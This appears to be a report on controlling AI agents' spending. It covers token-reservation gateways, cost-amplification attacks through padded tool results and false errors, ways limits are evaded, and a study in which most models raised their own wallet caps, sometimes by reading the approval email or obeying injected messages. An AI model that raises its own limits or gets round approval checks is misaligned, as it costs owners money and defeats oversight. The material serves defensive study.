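Software can make better estimates by learning from earlier calls, which brought Khan's median down to 2.1 times the actual cost. It can also have the provider count the prompt's tokens first, which brings the reservation within about 10 per cent of the actual cost but adds between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds to each call. The delay would hardly matter for the shop's mail agent, because the people it answers expect to wait, but it would make a live chat feel slow.

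### Tokens the user never sees

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Providers charge for the tokens in these steps but may not show them to the user. Khan estimates that the hidden tokens amount to 5 to 50 times the visible text. At $15 per million tokens, a 500-token answer costs 0.75 cents, and 25,000 hidden tokens would add 37.5 cents.

According to Khan, a limit on output length does not cover hidden reasoning tokens, so a reservation based on it can be far too low. A limit that counts reasoning and answer together would remove the problem, so each provider and setting is worth checking. Khan recommends the separate controls some providers offer, such as a maximum number of reasoning tokens per call. Software can add that maximum to its reservation, which makes the estimate safe but even more wasteful. On tasks with long reasoning, Khan saw reservations of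 12 to 40 times the actual cost.

### Running up someone else's bill

An attacker can cause these overruns deliberately. The security organisation OWASP (2026) ranks *unbounded consumption* sixth in its list of risks for applications built on language models, up from tenth in 2025. The term covers any application that does not adequately control how much its users or inputs can make it consume.

The older version mostly concerned attacks that make a service unavailable. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the new version concentrates on requests that cost the attacker almost nothing and the victim a great deal. The new version calls for spending caps and token-counting controls, since limiting requests is no longer enough. OWASP drew on hundreds of experts and thousands of incidents for the list, but the rankings reflect judgements about importance, not how often attacks happen.

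The entry also gives figures, quoted by SC Media, for how cost grows with context. A turn costs about a tenth of a cent at the start of a session and about 50 cents by turn 100. If the cost rose evenly, the 100 turns would cost about $25 in total, and a rate limiter would not flag any single request as unusual. An attacker with many sessions could run up hundreds of dollars.

Forcepoint, a security software company, demonstrated another attack from OWASP's list. A simulated research assistant consulted a source that an attacker had filled with related topics, and each result suggested more of them to look up. Without limits, the agent made 500 tool calls, which would cost $10 at an assumed price of 2 cents each. A second agent made one call. It had a call budget, a limit on how many levels of follow-up it could pursue, and a *circuit breaker*, which is software that stops a run when it detects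 too many new tasks.

The contrast comes partly from the demonstration's design. Forcepoint chose to end the demonstration at 500, so the unlimited agent could have gone on. The protected agent had three safeguards, and the published result does not separate their effects. A research assistant that stops after one call may also be little use, so a fair comparison would measure whether the protected agent could still finish a legitimate task. Forcepoint told SC Media that it had not yet seen this attack outside a simulation.

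TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* also reports Forcepoint's more general warning that a badly configured automation can cause the same costs without an attacker, which fits Khan's catalogue better. Singh, the Forcepoint researcher who ran the demonstration, thinks the harder problem is deciding who should notice, because security teams rarely watch the bills and finance departments rarely look at how an agent works.

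## A gateway that reserves an agent's tokens before each call

Khan's library reserves money inside the same program that runs the agent, so a coding agent that can edit the program could raise its own limit. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) puts the reservation in a *gateway*, a separate service that relays every call the agent makes to a model or a tool. The gateway belongs to the *host*, the software the operator uses to run and supervise the task. The operator's platform keeps the passwords for the models and tools, so the agent cannot call them without going through the gateway.

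The design is meant to counter attacks that run up a bill. Suppose the shop has a second agent, which handles returns by looking up an order, checking that it qualifies and issuing a refund. An attacker may control anything this agent reads through its tools, including documents, database records and error messages. The attacker could put a huge block of text in an order note, or make a tool report false errors so that the agent keeps retrying. The agent might still issue the correct refund, but at several times the normal cost.

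Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot change the budget rules or the stored counts, and cannot get around the gateway. They also assume that the model provider counts tokens correctly and enforces a maximum length for each answer, and that the host has its own reliable access to the order records. The design offers no protection if someone breaks into the host.

### The four steps of a call

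Before each model call, the gateway works out a *quote*, the most tokens the call could use:

quote = input tokens + metering margin + maximum output

The input is the entire request, including the instructions, the tool descriptions and the conversation so far. The metering margin is a fixed allowance for counting errors. The maximum output has to include any hidden reasoning tokens, or the quote could be too low. For a request with 5,900 input tokens, a margin of 100 and a maximum output of 2,000, the quote is 8,000 tokens.

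Every call then goes through four steps.

1. **Reserve.** The gateway deducts the quote from the budget of the agent's current subtask and saves a record of the reservation. If the budget is too small, it refuses the call.
2. **Dispatch.** The gateway records that it is sending the call, then sends it.
3. **Settle.** The provider reports how many tokens the call used. The gateway charges that number, even if the call failed, and returns the rest of the reservation.
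4. **Verify and release.** The gateway checks the result and any side effects before it passes the result to the agent. It can withhold a result that the operator has already paid for.

The records from the first two steps matter if the gateway crashes or the provider's reply gets lost. The call may have used tokens, so the gateway keeps the whole reservation set aside until it learns what happened, instead of just resending the call.

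A tool call may use no tokens itself, but its result becomes input to the next model call, where the gateway counts it. The gateway also limits the number and length of tool calls and the size of their results. Otherwise, an agent could run tools indefinitely without using any of its token budget.

### Why spending stays under the cap

The gateway's *ledger*, its record of every token in the run's budget, always satisfies one equation:

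cap = settled + in flight + held by subtasks + unallocated + recovery pool

The table shows a run with a cap of 100,000 tokens, a recovery pool of 20,000 reserved for interrupted subtasks, and a grant of 30,000 for the first subtask. Tokens "in flight" are reserved for calls that have not yet settled.

| Event | Settled | In flight | Held by subtask | Unallocated | Recovery pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
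| The run starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| The subtask receives its grant | 0 | 0 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| The gateway reserves 8,000 for a call | 0 | 8,000 | 22,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| The call settles at 6,900 | 6,900 | 0 | 23,100 | 50,000 | 20,000 |

Every row adds up to 100,000 because each event only moves tokens from one column to another. The gateway starts a call only if its quote fits in the balance it will draw from, so no balance falls below zero. If the call uses no more than its quote, its reservation covers all the tokens it uses. Settled spending therefore equals the cap minus four amounts that are never negative, so it cannot exceed the cap.

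The argument also holds when several calls run at once. The gateway makes each change to the ledger as one indivisible step, so two calls cannot reserve the same tokens.

Reserving tokens this way fails if a call uses more than its quote. If a call quoted at 8,000 tokens used 9,000, the provider would already have charged for 1,000 tokens that the gateway had not reserved. Chen and colleagues treat this as an infrastructure fault. The gateway stops sending calls and ends the run, but the run may already be over its cap.

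The cap limits tokens, but providers usually charge more for output than for input. At assumed prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, 100,000 tokens could cost from 30 cents to $1.50. An operator who wants a limit in dollars could use the same ledger and convert each quote to dollars.

### One grant for each subtask

Before the run, the host loads a fixed list of subtasks and the dependencies between them. For a product return, the subtasks could be finding the order, checking that it qualifies and issuing the refund. The agent can plan freely within a subtask, but it cannot add subtasks or otherwise change the list.

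When the agent finishes a subtask, the host checks the order records to confirm the result. It does not accept a statement from the agent or a tool as proof that the work is complete. The host then issues a certificate that unlocks the next subtask, and any unused tokens return to the unallocated pool. If the first subtask used 21,600 of its 30,000 tokens, the remaining 8,400 would raise the pool to 58,400.

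Each subtask gets an ordinary grant only once, to keep retries from using up tokens that later subtasks need. If every retry brought a new grant, an attacker who made the first subtask fail could get it another 30,000 tokens, reducing the unallocated pool from 50,000 to 20,000. The cap would still limit the operator's total spending, but the later subtasks might not have enough tokens left to issue the refund.

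The host records the grant under the subtask's entry in the fixed list. Restarting the agent, renaming it or rebuilding its conversation does not create a new entry, so the agent gets no new tokens. The record also persists when the host restarts.

The host sets the grant 2 per cent above the quote for the subtask's first call or an estimate based on earlier runs without an attack, whichever is larger. The estimate has to allow for reservations as well as actual use. If three calls used 6,900, 7,200 and 7,500 tokens, the total was 21,600. But if the quote for the third call was 8,600, the subtask needed 6,900 + 7,200 + 8,600 = 22,700 tokens to start that call.

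Chen and colleagues start with the 95th percentile of these needs across their training tasks, using the most demanding subtask in each. They then add a correction for unusually demanding tasks. To calculate it, they measure how far each task exceeded an estimate made from the others and rank these excesses from smallest to largest. With *n* training tasks, the correction is the excess at position 0.95 × (*n* + 1), rounded up, which is the 58th when there are 60 tasks.

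The published tests do not fit this procedure well. One group had only three training tasks, but the formula selects position four. A failed training task also counts as an infinite excess. In the banking group, which had 58 training tasks, two failures would make the correction infinite, and Chen and colleagues' rule would then bar the host from using it. The agents failed about half of the banking test tasks. Chen and colleagues may have repeated training runs until enough succeeded, but they do not explain this, and repetition would not help with only three tasks. It is therefore unclear how the host set the grants in the tests, though the proof about the cap still holds because it covers grants of any size.

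If the host cannot provide the full grant, it does not start the subtask. It must not give a smaller grant, shorten the permitted answers or use the recovery pool to make up the difference.

### A recovery pool that nobody refills

A subtask can fail for innocent reasons, such as running out of tokens or meeting a temporary fault like a tool timeout. The gateway also freezes a subtask if it detects a loop, using fixed thresholds for identical calls, repeated errors and lack of progress. Ending the whole task each time would waste work the host has already confirmed, but a fresh grant would reward an attacker for causing the interruption.

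Chen and colleagues therefore set aside a separate pool when the run starts. In their tests, the pool was 10 per cent of the cap, and each run could make at most three recovery attempts, however many subtasks failed. In the example, the pool is 20,000 tokens. If two attempts use 7,000 each, 6,000 remain, so a third attempt cannot begin with a call quoted at 8,000. Unused reservations return to the pool, which receives no other tokens.

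At the start of an attempt, the host checks whether the refund went through before the interruption. If it did, the agent must not issue it again. If the host cannot find out, it does not let the agent repeat the action. The host then gives the agent a new conversation built from confirmed facts, without any results the gateway withheld. Otherwise, the agent could read the attacker's block of text again and use up the pool as it used up its grant.

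### Tests on customer-service tasks

Chen and colleagues tested the design on *τ²-bench*, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent uses tools to help a customer played by another program. They used 127 test tasks in airline, retail, telecom, banking and mock settings. The comparison agent received the same list of subtasks but had no token budgets, certificates or recovery pool.

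Without an attack, the gateway made little difference overall. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, the agent completed 76 per cent of the tasks and used about 180,000 tokens per task, with or without the gateway. The gateway version used 9 per cent more tokens on telecom tasks, however, and 20 per cent fewer on banking tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the success rate was 86 per cent with the gateway and 83 per cent without it, a difference of about four tasks.

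Chen and colleagues then simulated three attacks. The first added long messages to the agent's conversation after tool calls, the second padded a tool's result with repeated text, and the third replaced tool results with false timeout errors. The table shows the results with Qwen for each attack at its highest strength.

| Attack | Tokens without the gateway | Tokens with the gateway | Change in success rate with the gateway |
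|---|---|---|---|
| Up to four added messages of 128 kilobytes | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower |
| One tool result padded with 512 kilobytes | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Up to four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

The gateway saved the most tokens against the padded tool result. As the padding grew from 64 to 512 kilobytes, the unprotected agent's token use more than tripled, while the agent behind the gateway stayed between about 201,000 and 219,000 tokens. This is probably because the unprotected agent reread the padding on every later call.

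Chen and colleagues call the added messages "persistent context amplification", but the agent probably read each message about once. Four messages of 128 kilobytes are as long as the largest padded result, yet they added only about 95,000 tokens to the unprotected agent's use, compared with 733,000 for the padding. The attack was therefore a weaker test of repeated reading than its name suggests.

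It was also the attack in which the gateway reduced the number of completed tasks the most. The success rate was 43 per cent with the gateway and 57 per cent without it, a difference of about 18 tasks. Dividing tokens by success rate gives about 495,000 tokens per completed task with the gateway and 482,000 without it, so the shop would have paid slightly more for each successful return, even though the gateway limited the total bill.

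The results with DeepSeek were similar. At the largest padding, token use fell from about 720,000 to 186,000. At the highest strength of the other two attacks, the gateway version used fewer tokens but also completed fewer tasks.

The recovery pool let the protected agent finish many more tasks. Across all strengths of each attack, success with Qwen rose from 21 to 58 per cent with added messages, from 23 to 64 per cent with padded results and from 31 to 55 per cent with false errors. The agents used between 19 and 39 per cent of the pool. Without recovery, the budget would have let an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the shop stop most returns by padding a single tool result.

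These tests do not show whether the token savings came from the token budgets, the limit on the size of tool results, or the host's practice of replacing the conversation with a short summary of facts between subtasks. The comparison agent had no token budget, so the tests also do not show whether the design does better than a plain cap. Chen and colleagues chose a cap for each model and setting but do not report its size, so it is unclear how close the runs came to it.

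The simulated attackers did not adapt to the defence, but used fixed text and at most four injections per task. An attacker who knew the rules could try to cause four interruptions, since the run allows only three recovery attempts. The attacker could also make each call a little longer without setting off the loop detector. The cap would still limit the bill in both cases, but the agent might not finish its work.

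The design also needs tasks that an operator can divide in advance and check against a database. Refunds meet these conditions, but a research agent often discovers its next step as it works, and no database can confirm that its conclusion is right. Such an agent could still use the ledger and the overall cap, without separate grants for subtasks.

### Saved copies and lost replies

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar procedure for agents that run for a long time, start other agents and save copies of themselves. The software treats each agent like an operating-system process and stores its resource records in a database. A charge counts against the agent and every agent above it, as memory use does in nested control groups.

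If a crash leaves the outcome unknown and no better figure is available, Agent libOS counts the full reservation as used. In the earlier example, it would deduct 8,000 tokens from the agent's budget although the call used 6,900. Chen and colleagues' gateway would keep the 8,000 tokens in flight. Both methods prevent the agent from using the same tokens again, which it could do if the software counted every lost reply as zero tokens.

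When someone starts a copy of an agent from a saved version, Agent libOS reserves the copy's budget from what the current parent has left. If copies kept their saved balance, someone could save an agent with 30,000 tokens left, let it use 25,000 and then start copies that each added another 30,000.

Zhang warns that these counts may not match the provider's charges, because the software may contact a provider several times for what it records as one call. The operator still has to compare the two.

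### Where products keep the count

Several products also place a budget between an agent and the services it uses, but they differ in what resets the count. AgentCore, a gateway from Amazon's cloud division AWS, has two kinds of limit. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* describes rate limits for each caller, tool or service, and its *Temporal policies* describes rules that can keep a running total for a session. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a dollar cap for each session. Docker's *Budget* describes caps on money, tokens and working time in Docker Agent, a program for running agents. Microsoft built TokenOps to count the cost of a whole run, even when several agents share the work.

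| Limit | Where the counter is | What starts a new count | How use can exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore rate limit | AWS's gateway | The next second or minute | The gateway admits requests if the limiter is unavailable |
| AgentCore session total | AWS's gateway | A new session ID, 24 idle hours or a policy change | A total of completed actions omits those in progress |
| LiteLLM session cap | LiteLLM's relay | A new session ID, or one hour by default | The relay adds the cost after each call |
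| Docker Agent | Memory of the program running the agent | A new session or a restart | The program checks only between turns |
| TokenOps | A shared store, with a local copy in each process | A new run | Local copies can be out of date by default |

AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* argues that limits belong in the gateway because every call passes through it and the agent's own code cannot change the rules. But an agent can still get around a limit if it can choose which counter applies to it. In AgentCore, the caller supplies the session ID, so a program that used five IDs could spend $500 under a limit of $100 per session.

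AgentCore closes this gap for some agents. According to AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation*, when an application calls an agent that runs on AWS's platform, a signed token carries the session ID into the agent's later calls. The agent cannot alter the token, so it cannot get around the limit by changing the ID, though the application that chose the ID still can. The gateway also ties each session to the caller's verified identity, so one customer cannot use up another's allowance by copying an ID. AWS suggests giving each user a fixed ID if a budget should cover several conversations.

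Changing an AgentCore policy also resets the count. When an operator adds or updates a session rule, AWS ends the open sessions, and each new session starts with an empty history. Suppose an agent has spent $80 of a $100 limit when the operator cuts the limit to $50. The agent could then spend another $50 in its next session, for a total of $130.

AgentCore's rate limits fail open, and AWS tells customers not to "rely solely on rate limits as a security boundary". According to AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway*, the gateway deducts only the estimated input tokens before a call and counts the output afterwards, so a long answer can take the agent past its limit. The limits apply per second or per minute, so they do not cap a day's total.

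Khan's test showed that LiteLLM can let through one call too many because it adds each call's cost after the call. Its hourly reset matters more for an agent that works all day. With a $5 cap, such an agent could spend the $5, wait for the counter to expire and repeat, reaching nearly $120 in a day under the same session ID.

In Docker Agent, sub-agents that use the same named budget share one balance, so an agent cannot get a larger budget by creating more of them. The count of spending does not reset with each message, and a user has to edit the configuration file to raise a limit. But Docker Agent keeps the count only in memory, so it returns to zero after a restart, even if the agent resumes a stored conversation. Operators often use software that restarts a program after a crash, which would also refill the budget. Docker Agent treats a model with no listed price as free and shows a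 warning, whereas Inspect reports an error.

TokenOps at first had a fault of this kind. In Microsoft's test, two agents ran in separate processes that each kept their own count, so each agent could spend the full $2 meant for the whole run. Microsoft fixed this by giving both agents one shared ledger. By default, though, each process still checks a local copy and updates the ledger just after a call, so the check before one call may miss the cost of another made at the same time. An operator can require a check of the shared ledger before every call, which adds a network round trip.

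Once TokenOps halts a run, it refuses all further calls until an operator resumes the run. But the check is a wrapper around the model client in the agent's program, so it covers only calls that go through the wrapper. If the agent can write and run code that can find the provider's API key, it can call the model directly. Chen and colleagues avoid this by keeping the keys on the operator's platform.

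Microsoft reports that in 27 trials, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and that 26 runs finished within their cap, compared with 18 without TokenOps. The figures do not measure whether the agents' answers were as good, and Microsoft notes that a cost cap does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Counting each run's tokens correctly does not limit how many runs someone can start. The shop therefore also needs a budget for each customer and one for its whole account, and the gateway has to deduct each call's tokens from all three budgets.

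## Spending caps that the spender could raise

Even a gateway that refuses every call over the limit doesn't control spending if the spender can change the limit. Cursor, a coding tool that charges customers for the AI models they use, had this flaw in 2025. *Two Clicks to $1M*, by the security company OX Security, describes how a new developer there spent his team's monthly Cursor budget in a few hours. After seeing a notice that he had exceeded the limit, he looked through his settings and found that he could raise the company's limit to more than $1 million, although he was not an administrator. The administrator got no notification.

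According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Set each member's usage quota in the team version*, the team-wide limit is the only hard cap on a Teams plan. Alerts about individual members do not stop anyone from spending. By default, then, any team member could raise the team's only hard cap.

Cursor offered a setting that let only administrators change the limit, but according to OX it was off by default. Cursor's documentation stated that "admins can increase the limit", and OX thought most teams would conclude that nobody else could. OX did not lose a million dollars, but it built a demonstration in which an outsider raised the limit through the account of a team member who had clicked a malicious link, so teams were at risk from outsiders as well as from their own members.

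OX told Cursor about the problem on 3 December 2025 and had received no answer when it published its account. By November 2026 Cursor had fixed the problem for some customers, though not necessarily because of OX's report. According to Cursor's *Spend limits*, only administrators can change a team's limit on a newer plan called The X Subscription. On older Teams and Enterprise plans, any member can still change it unless an administrator has turned on the setting that prevents this.

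Cursor's enterprise customers can also set limits for individuals and groups, and only administrators may change them. When several limits apply to one person, Cursor uses the highest, unlike nested Linux control groups, where the strictest limit applies. So if an administrator cuts the team's limit from $200 to $100 per person, someone with an individual limit of $500 can still spend $500.

OX found no such flaw in products from Anthropic, OpenAI and Windsurf, where ordinary members could not change spending limits. It also criticised Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, for having no spending cap by default. AWS told ITPro, as reported in *Developer accidentally spends company’s entire Cursor budget in one sitting*, that this was not a security issue because customers set the permissions for changing their quotas. Those permissions control who can raise a limit, but they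 don't give customers a default spending cap.

### Ten models and a one-cent cap

An AI agent may raise its own spending cap just because it blocks the task, much as the AI Scientist edited its timeout. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I-HITL* at Cornell Tech and Yale, using a wallet from the payments company Circle. The wallet lets an agent spend USDC, a digital currency worth a dollar per unit.

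Circle stores the limit, tracks spending and enforces the limit on its own systems. It says it rejects any payment over the owner's limit, and that a wallet without a custom limit can move 100 USDC a month. Circle's *Skill*, a set of instructions written for agents, lets an agent read its limits freely but requires a human to confirm any change. The owner confirms by email, but in the tests the agent could read that email account, as many personal assistants can, so it had access to the approval channel.

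The wallet held 10 USDC and was capped at one cent per payment, one cent a day, 30 cents a week and one dollar a month. Breckenridge and colleagues asked the agent to pay three invoices of one cent each and did not mention the caps or how to change them. The agent had standing instructions to stop and ask if a request conflicted with the user's constraints. But the researchers also told it in the task that it was working without human supervision, which may have made asking seem pointless.

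Ten models had 20 runs each, and nine of them raised the cap in at least one run. The tenth, Claude Opus 5.5, never tried to. It paid as much as the cap allowed and reported the remaining invoices to the user. In one published run, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the daily cap from one cent to five dollars to pay three cents, and mentioned the change in its final report. It could have stayed within every cap by paying one invoice a day for three days.

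More capable models were not consistently better or worse at respecting the cap. Behaviour also varied between runs of the same model, so an agent could respect its cap for weeks and then raise it, or its owner could switch to a model that does so more often. Even the model that never raised the cap in its 20 runs might sometimes do so, since a model that raised it 14 per cent of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of the same result. The sums were also tiny, and the tests do not show whether the same models would raise a cap from $1,000 to $5,000.

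Two further tests added an attacker. When an email urged the agent to raise its cap to pay the invoices, seven models did so, fewer than without the email. Some models recognised the email as a probable attack and left the decision to the user. In the other test, the agent only had to summarise the inbox, but five models raised the cap and paid an attacker posing as the user. The Qwen and DeepSeek models did this often, while the GPT and Claude models largely resisted. Yet all the GPT models and all but one of the Claude models had raised the cap at least once when there was no attacker, so teaching a model to recognise attacks evidently doesn't teach it not to change its own limits.

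### Why the agent's own computer cannot carry the approval

Breckenridge and colleagues also proved that changing the messages cannot fix some approval schemes. They consider an owner, a service that enforces the limit, and a computer between them that the agent controls. The service must accept approvals the owner gives and reject any the owner did not give. No scheme can do both if every message between the owner and the service passes through the agent's computer.

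Suppose the shop's support manager must approve an increase from 50 messages to 80, and her only link to the mail server is a computer that the agent controls. The agent imitates her side of the exchange and answers yes, without ever passing her the request. The server receives exactly what it would have received if she had approved, so it can't accept her real approvals without also accepting the agent's imitations.

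The proof assumes the worst case, in which the agent has full control of the computer. It also assumes that the manager and the server share no secret at the start, though a password agreed in advance would protect her only until she typed it into that computer. Breckenridge and colleagues accept that sandboxes and restricted permissions often work in practice, but an approval scheme that depends on these protections fails whenever they fail.

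A trusted device outside the agent's control can help, provided the agent can imitate neither the owner to the device nor the device to the service. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a secure scheme exists exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- Between owner and device, either the device can show the owner something the agent cannot read, or the owner can send the device something the agent cannot forge.
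- Between device and service, either the service can send the device something the agent cannot read, or the device can send the service something the agent cannot forge.

A private screen is enough to meet the first condition, even if the device has no buttons. The device shows the manager "raise the limit to 80" and a new code, which she types into the agent's computer. The agent could not have known the code before she typed it, so when the device receives the code, this confirms that she saw the request and approved it. The device then signs the request with a secret key, and the server checks the signature. The code works only for that request, so the agent cannot use it to raise the limit to 800.

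The second condition usually depends on *attestation*, which is signed evidence, traceable to a manufacturer, that a genuine device created a particular key. Without attestation, the server cannot distinguish the manager's device from a program that the agent runs in its place.

The owner may also want to let the agent approve its own requests, perhaps because the requests are a nuisance. A device can prevent this only if the owner cannot copy the key out of it. Breckenridge and colleagues call a scheme *strong* if it withstands such an owner. A strong scheme also gives the service evidence that a person approved the action, so the owner cannot later blame the agent.

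Several familiar security products do not meet the conditions.

| Method | Secure with an honest owner | Secure if the owner tries to delegate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message or email | No | No | The agent may be able to read the code, which is not tied to one action |
| Security key without a screen | No | No | The agent's computer chooses what a press of the button approves |
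| Approval app such as Duo Mobile | No | No | The service gets no proof that the key belongs to a genuine app |
| Ledger hardware wallet, recoverable key | Yes | No | The owner can copy the key and give it to the agent |
| Ledger hardware wallet, key that never leaves it | Yes | Yes | The wallet has its own screen and buttons |

The security key fails because a manager who presses its button has to trust the agent's computer to show her what she is approving. This is the most surprising failure, since the key protects its secret very well. The Ledger results describe what the hardware could support if someone wrote a suitable app for it.

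### Countersign

Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype called Countersign that uses an ordinary phone as the trusted device. When the owner enrols, the phone creates a signing key in its secure hardware and sends the service evidence, backed by Google or Apple, that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app. To approve a request, the owner reads it on the phone and confirms with a fingerprint or face scan. The phone then signs the exact text on the screen. The core of the service is about 800 lines of code, and the core of each phone app is about 150. A company that already runs an approval app could therefore probably add the method without much work.

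The prototype still depends on the phone's operating system to show the right text. On Android, the service can ask with every approval for fresh evidence that nobody has modified the system, though this would miss an attack on its core made since the phone last started. On an iPhone, the service cannot check whether someone has removed Apple's restrictions, and it has to trust the app to require the face or fingerprint scan. Breckenridge and colleagues have not yet designed a way to recover a lost key.

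Countersign also cannot make the owner pay attention. A manager who confirms every request without reading it still gives valid approvals. The paper leaves this problem aside, along with sequences of requests that are harmless one at a time. An agent that got approval for ten more messages 45 times would raise its limit from 50 to 500.

### Circle's warning

Breckenridge and colleagues reported their results to Circle on 22 September 2026. Circle acknowledged the report and added a warning to its documentation that customers should never give an AI agent unrestricted access to their email account, because anyone who can read their email can change the wallet's spending policies. What appears to be an earlier version of the page described this access as an option that would let an agent log in for its owner and "perform all wallet operations".

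Breckenridge and colleagues call the warning sensible but think it wrongly puts the burden on customers, who have to keep the agent out of the inbox. Many will find this inconvenient, and an agent may have another route to the inbox, such as a browser that is already logged in. Circle has not changed the approval process, so the impossibility result still applies. Breckenridge and colleagues recommend that Circle require approval through a device that meets their conditions.

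They also believe other companies' agent wallets share the weakness, but tested only Circle's. With any of these wallets, a customer can limit her losses by depositing only what she can afford to lose, because the agent cannot spend more than the balance even if it raises the cap.

### Asking for more

An agent that may not raise its limit still needs a way to ask for an increase, or it will leave useful work unfinished. Cloudflare plans to let agents request more money when they reach the limits on their wallets, with the account owner deciding, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare gives AI agents wallets with built-in spending controls*. At some of Anthropic's business customers, employees who reach the included usage limit can click a link to ask their company's administrators for more, and only the administrators can grant it. OpenAI lets owners and administrators manage the limits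 in ChatGPT Enterprise. Similarly, neither an American broker's customer nor the user of a delegated control group in the Linux kernel can loosen the limit set above it.

Only the manager's approval needs a secure channel. If someone forges a request for 30 more messages, the manager receives a pointless question, but the limit stays at 50 unless she approves the increase. The agent can therefore send its request by any route, including through a computer it controls, but the manager's answer must reach the server by a route the agent doesn't control.

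The manager's decision also depends on what the request page shows her. Breckenridge and colleagues criticise an approval package from World, which runs an identity system, because the package's published version shows people a description the agent wrote. An agent that has read a hostile email might describe a tenfold increase in its limit as a small correction. In the shop, the request page should take the current limit, the messages already used and the proposed limit from the mail server, and display the agent's reasons separately. It should also limit how often the agent can ask, since a manager who gets twenty requests a day will probably stop reading them.

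### A payment with no cap

In February 2026, Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent built by OpenAI employee Nik Pash, gave away its entire holding of one cryptocurrency in a single transfer, without needing to raise a cap. Pash, writing as pashpashpash, put the loss at roughly $450,000 in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) gives a figure of $441,000.

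Pash had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 and told it to do as it liked. Strangers then created a coin in its name and gave the agent 5 per cent of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the coin and sending it to people who begged for money online.

A software error made the agent's stored conversation unusable, and Pash had to start a new one. The agent read its old records and resumed its habit, but it had lost track of the 52 million tokens. When a stranger asked for about $320, it bought roughly $300 worth of the coin and checked its balance only afterward. It mistook the whole balance for the coins it had just bought and sent them all.

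According to the OECD's entry, which is labeled "AI generated", the agent misunderstood a request for a small donation. According to Pash's more detailed account, the agent understood the request but was wrong about its balance, and nobody had attacked it. Better memory might have prevented this mistake, but a cap on each payment would have worked whatever the agent believed. The transfer was about 1,500 times as large as the agent intended. A wallet that refused any payment above $1,000 would have blocked it and still allowed the usual gifts.

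Pash describes no limit on payment size, so the only cap was the wallet's balance. He had set the balance at $50,000, and strangers raised it about tenfold by giving the agent tokens. An operator who relies on the balance as a cap therefore has to move unexpected deposits out of the agent's reach, or have the agent receive money in a separate wallet that it cannot spend from.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes compensating users for such failures. A company that provides an agent promises, for example, that no payment will exceed a certain amount, and deposits money to back the promise. It records the promise on a public ledger, where it cannot change the terms later. If a user reports a breach and an independent verifier confirms it from the agent's records, the user receives a fixed sum from the deposit.

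Nobody can secretly raise this limit, but nothing enforces it at the time of payment. In tests covering several kinds of promise, the system detected a violation in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8 per cent after Hua and colleagues made the agents keep more structured records. The payout also has to be large enough to matter. One of their examples is 0.1 ether, a cryptocurrency amount worth a few hundred dollars at most recent prices, which would have covered very little of a $450,000 loss.

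### Coinbase's controls

A cryptocurrency wallet needs a cryptographic signature for every payment, so the component that signs is a natural place to enforce a cap. Coinbase's *CDP Wallet Policies* describes developer wallets that check rules, such as a maximum amount, each time they sign. Coinbase gives the example of AIXBT, a trading bot that lost more than 55 ether in March 2025 after an attacker got into its dashboard. A cap on each payment would have forced the attacker to make several smaller transfers, giving the owner more time to react. But if the same dashboard had controlled the cap, the attacker could have raised it first.

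In November 2026 Coinbase added limits to Coinbase for Agents, a product that lets customers' AI agents trade for them. According to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026), a customer can limit the size of each trade and the total an agent may trade in 24 hours. If those limits were $200 and $1,000, an agent could make five $200 trades in a day, but with only the daily limit it could put the full $1,000 into one mistaken trade.

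The third control, auto-stop, halts the agent when the portfolio has lost a percentage that the customer chooses. The agent cannot trade again until the customer turns trading back on in the Coinbase app. The agent cannot do this through its normal trading connection, but an agent that can also operate the customer's phone might reach the app, and Coinbase's announcement, as PYMNTS quotes it, does not mention any further check. Auto-stop prevents further trades but does not guarantee a maximum loss. With a 10 per cent threshold, it triggers when a $10,000 portfolio falls below $9,000, but the agent's existing investments can keep losing value.

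## Limits on how fast data can leave a data centre

A spending cap can limit a loss because money leaves an account one payment at a time. Stealing an AI model also takes time, because the thief has to copy a very large file of the model's *weights*, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model on other computers, without the safeguards of the company that trained it, and the company cannot get the copy back.

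Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a budget meant to slow the theft of model weights. Anthropic introduced these protections, known as ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The protections include more than 100 new security controls, many of them common at other security-conscious organisations. Anthropic considered its *egress bandwidth controls* more experimental. These limit how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights.

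### Thirteen minutes or nine days

The limit works because weights are large and ordinary output is small. A 500-word answer takes up about 3 kilobytes, while Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte". A connection can therefore carry many answers at a speed that would make copying the weights very slow. The time a transfer takes is

seconds = 8 × size in bytes / rate in bits per second,

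where the 8 converts bytes to bits. The sizes and speeds in this table are illustrative, since Anthropic's report gives no figure for its limit.

| What leaves | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 9 days |
| Source code, 1 gigabyte | Under 1 second | 80 seconds | 13 minutes |
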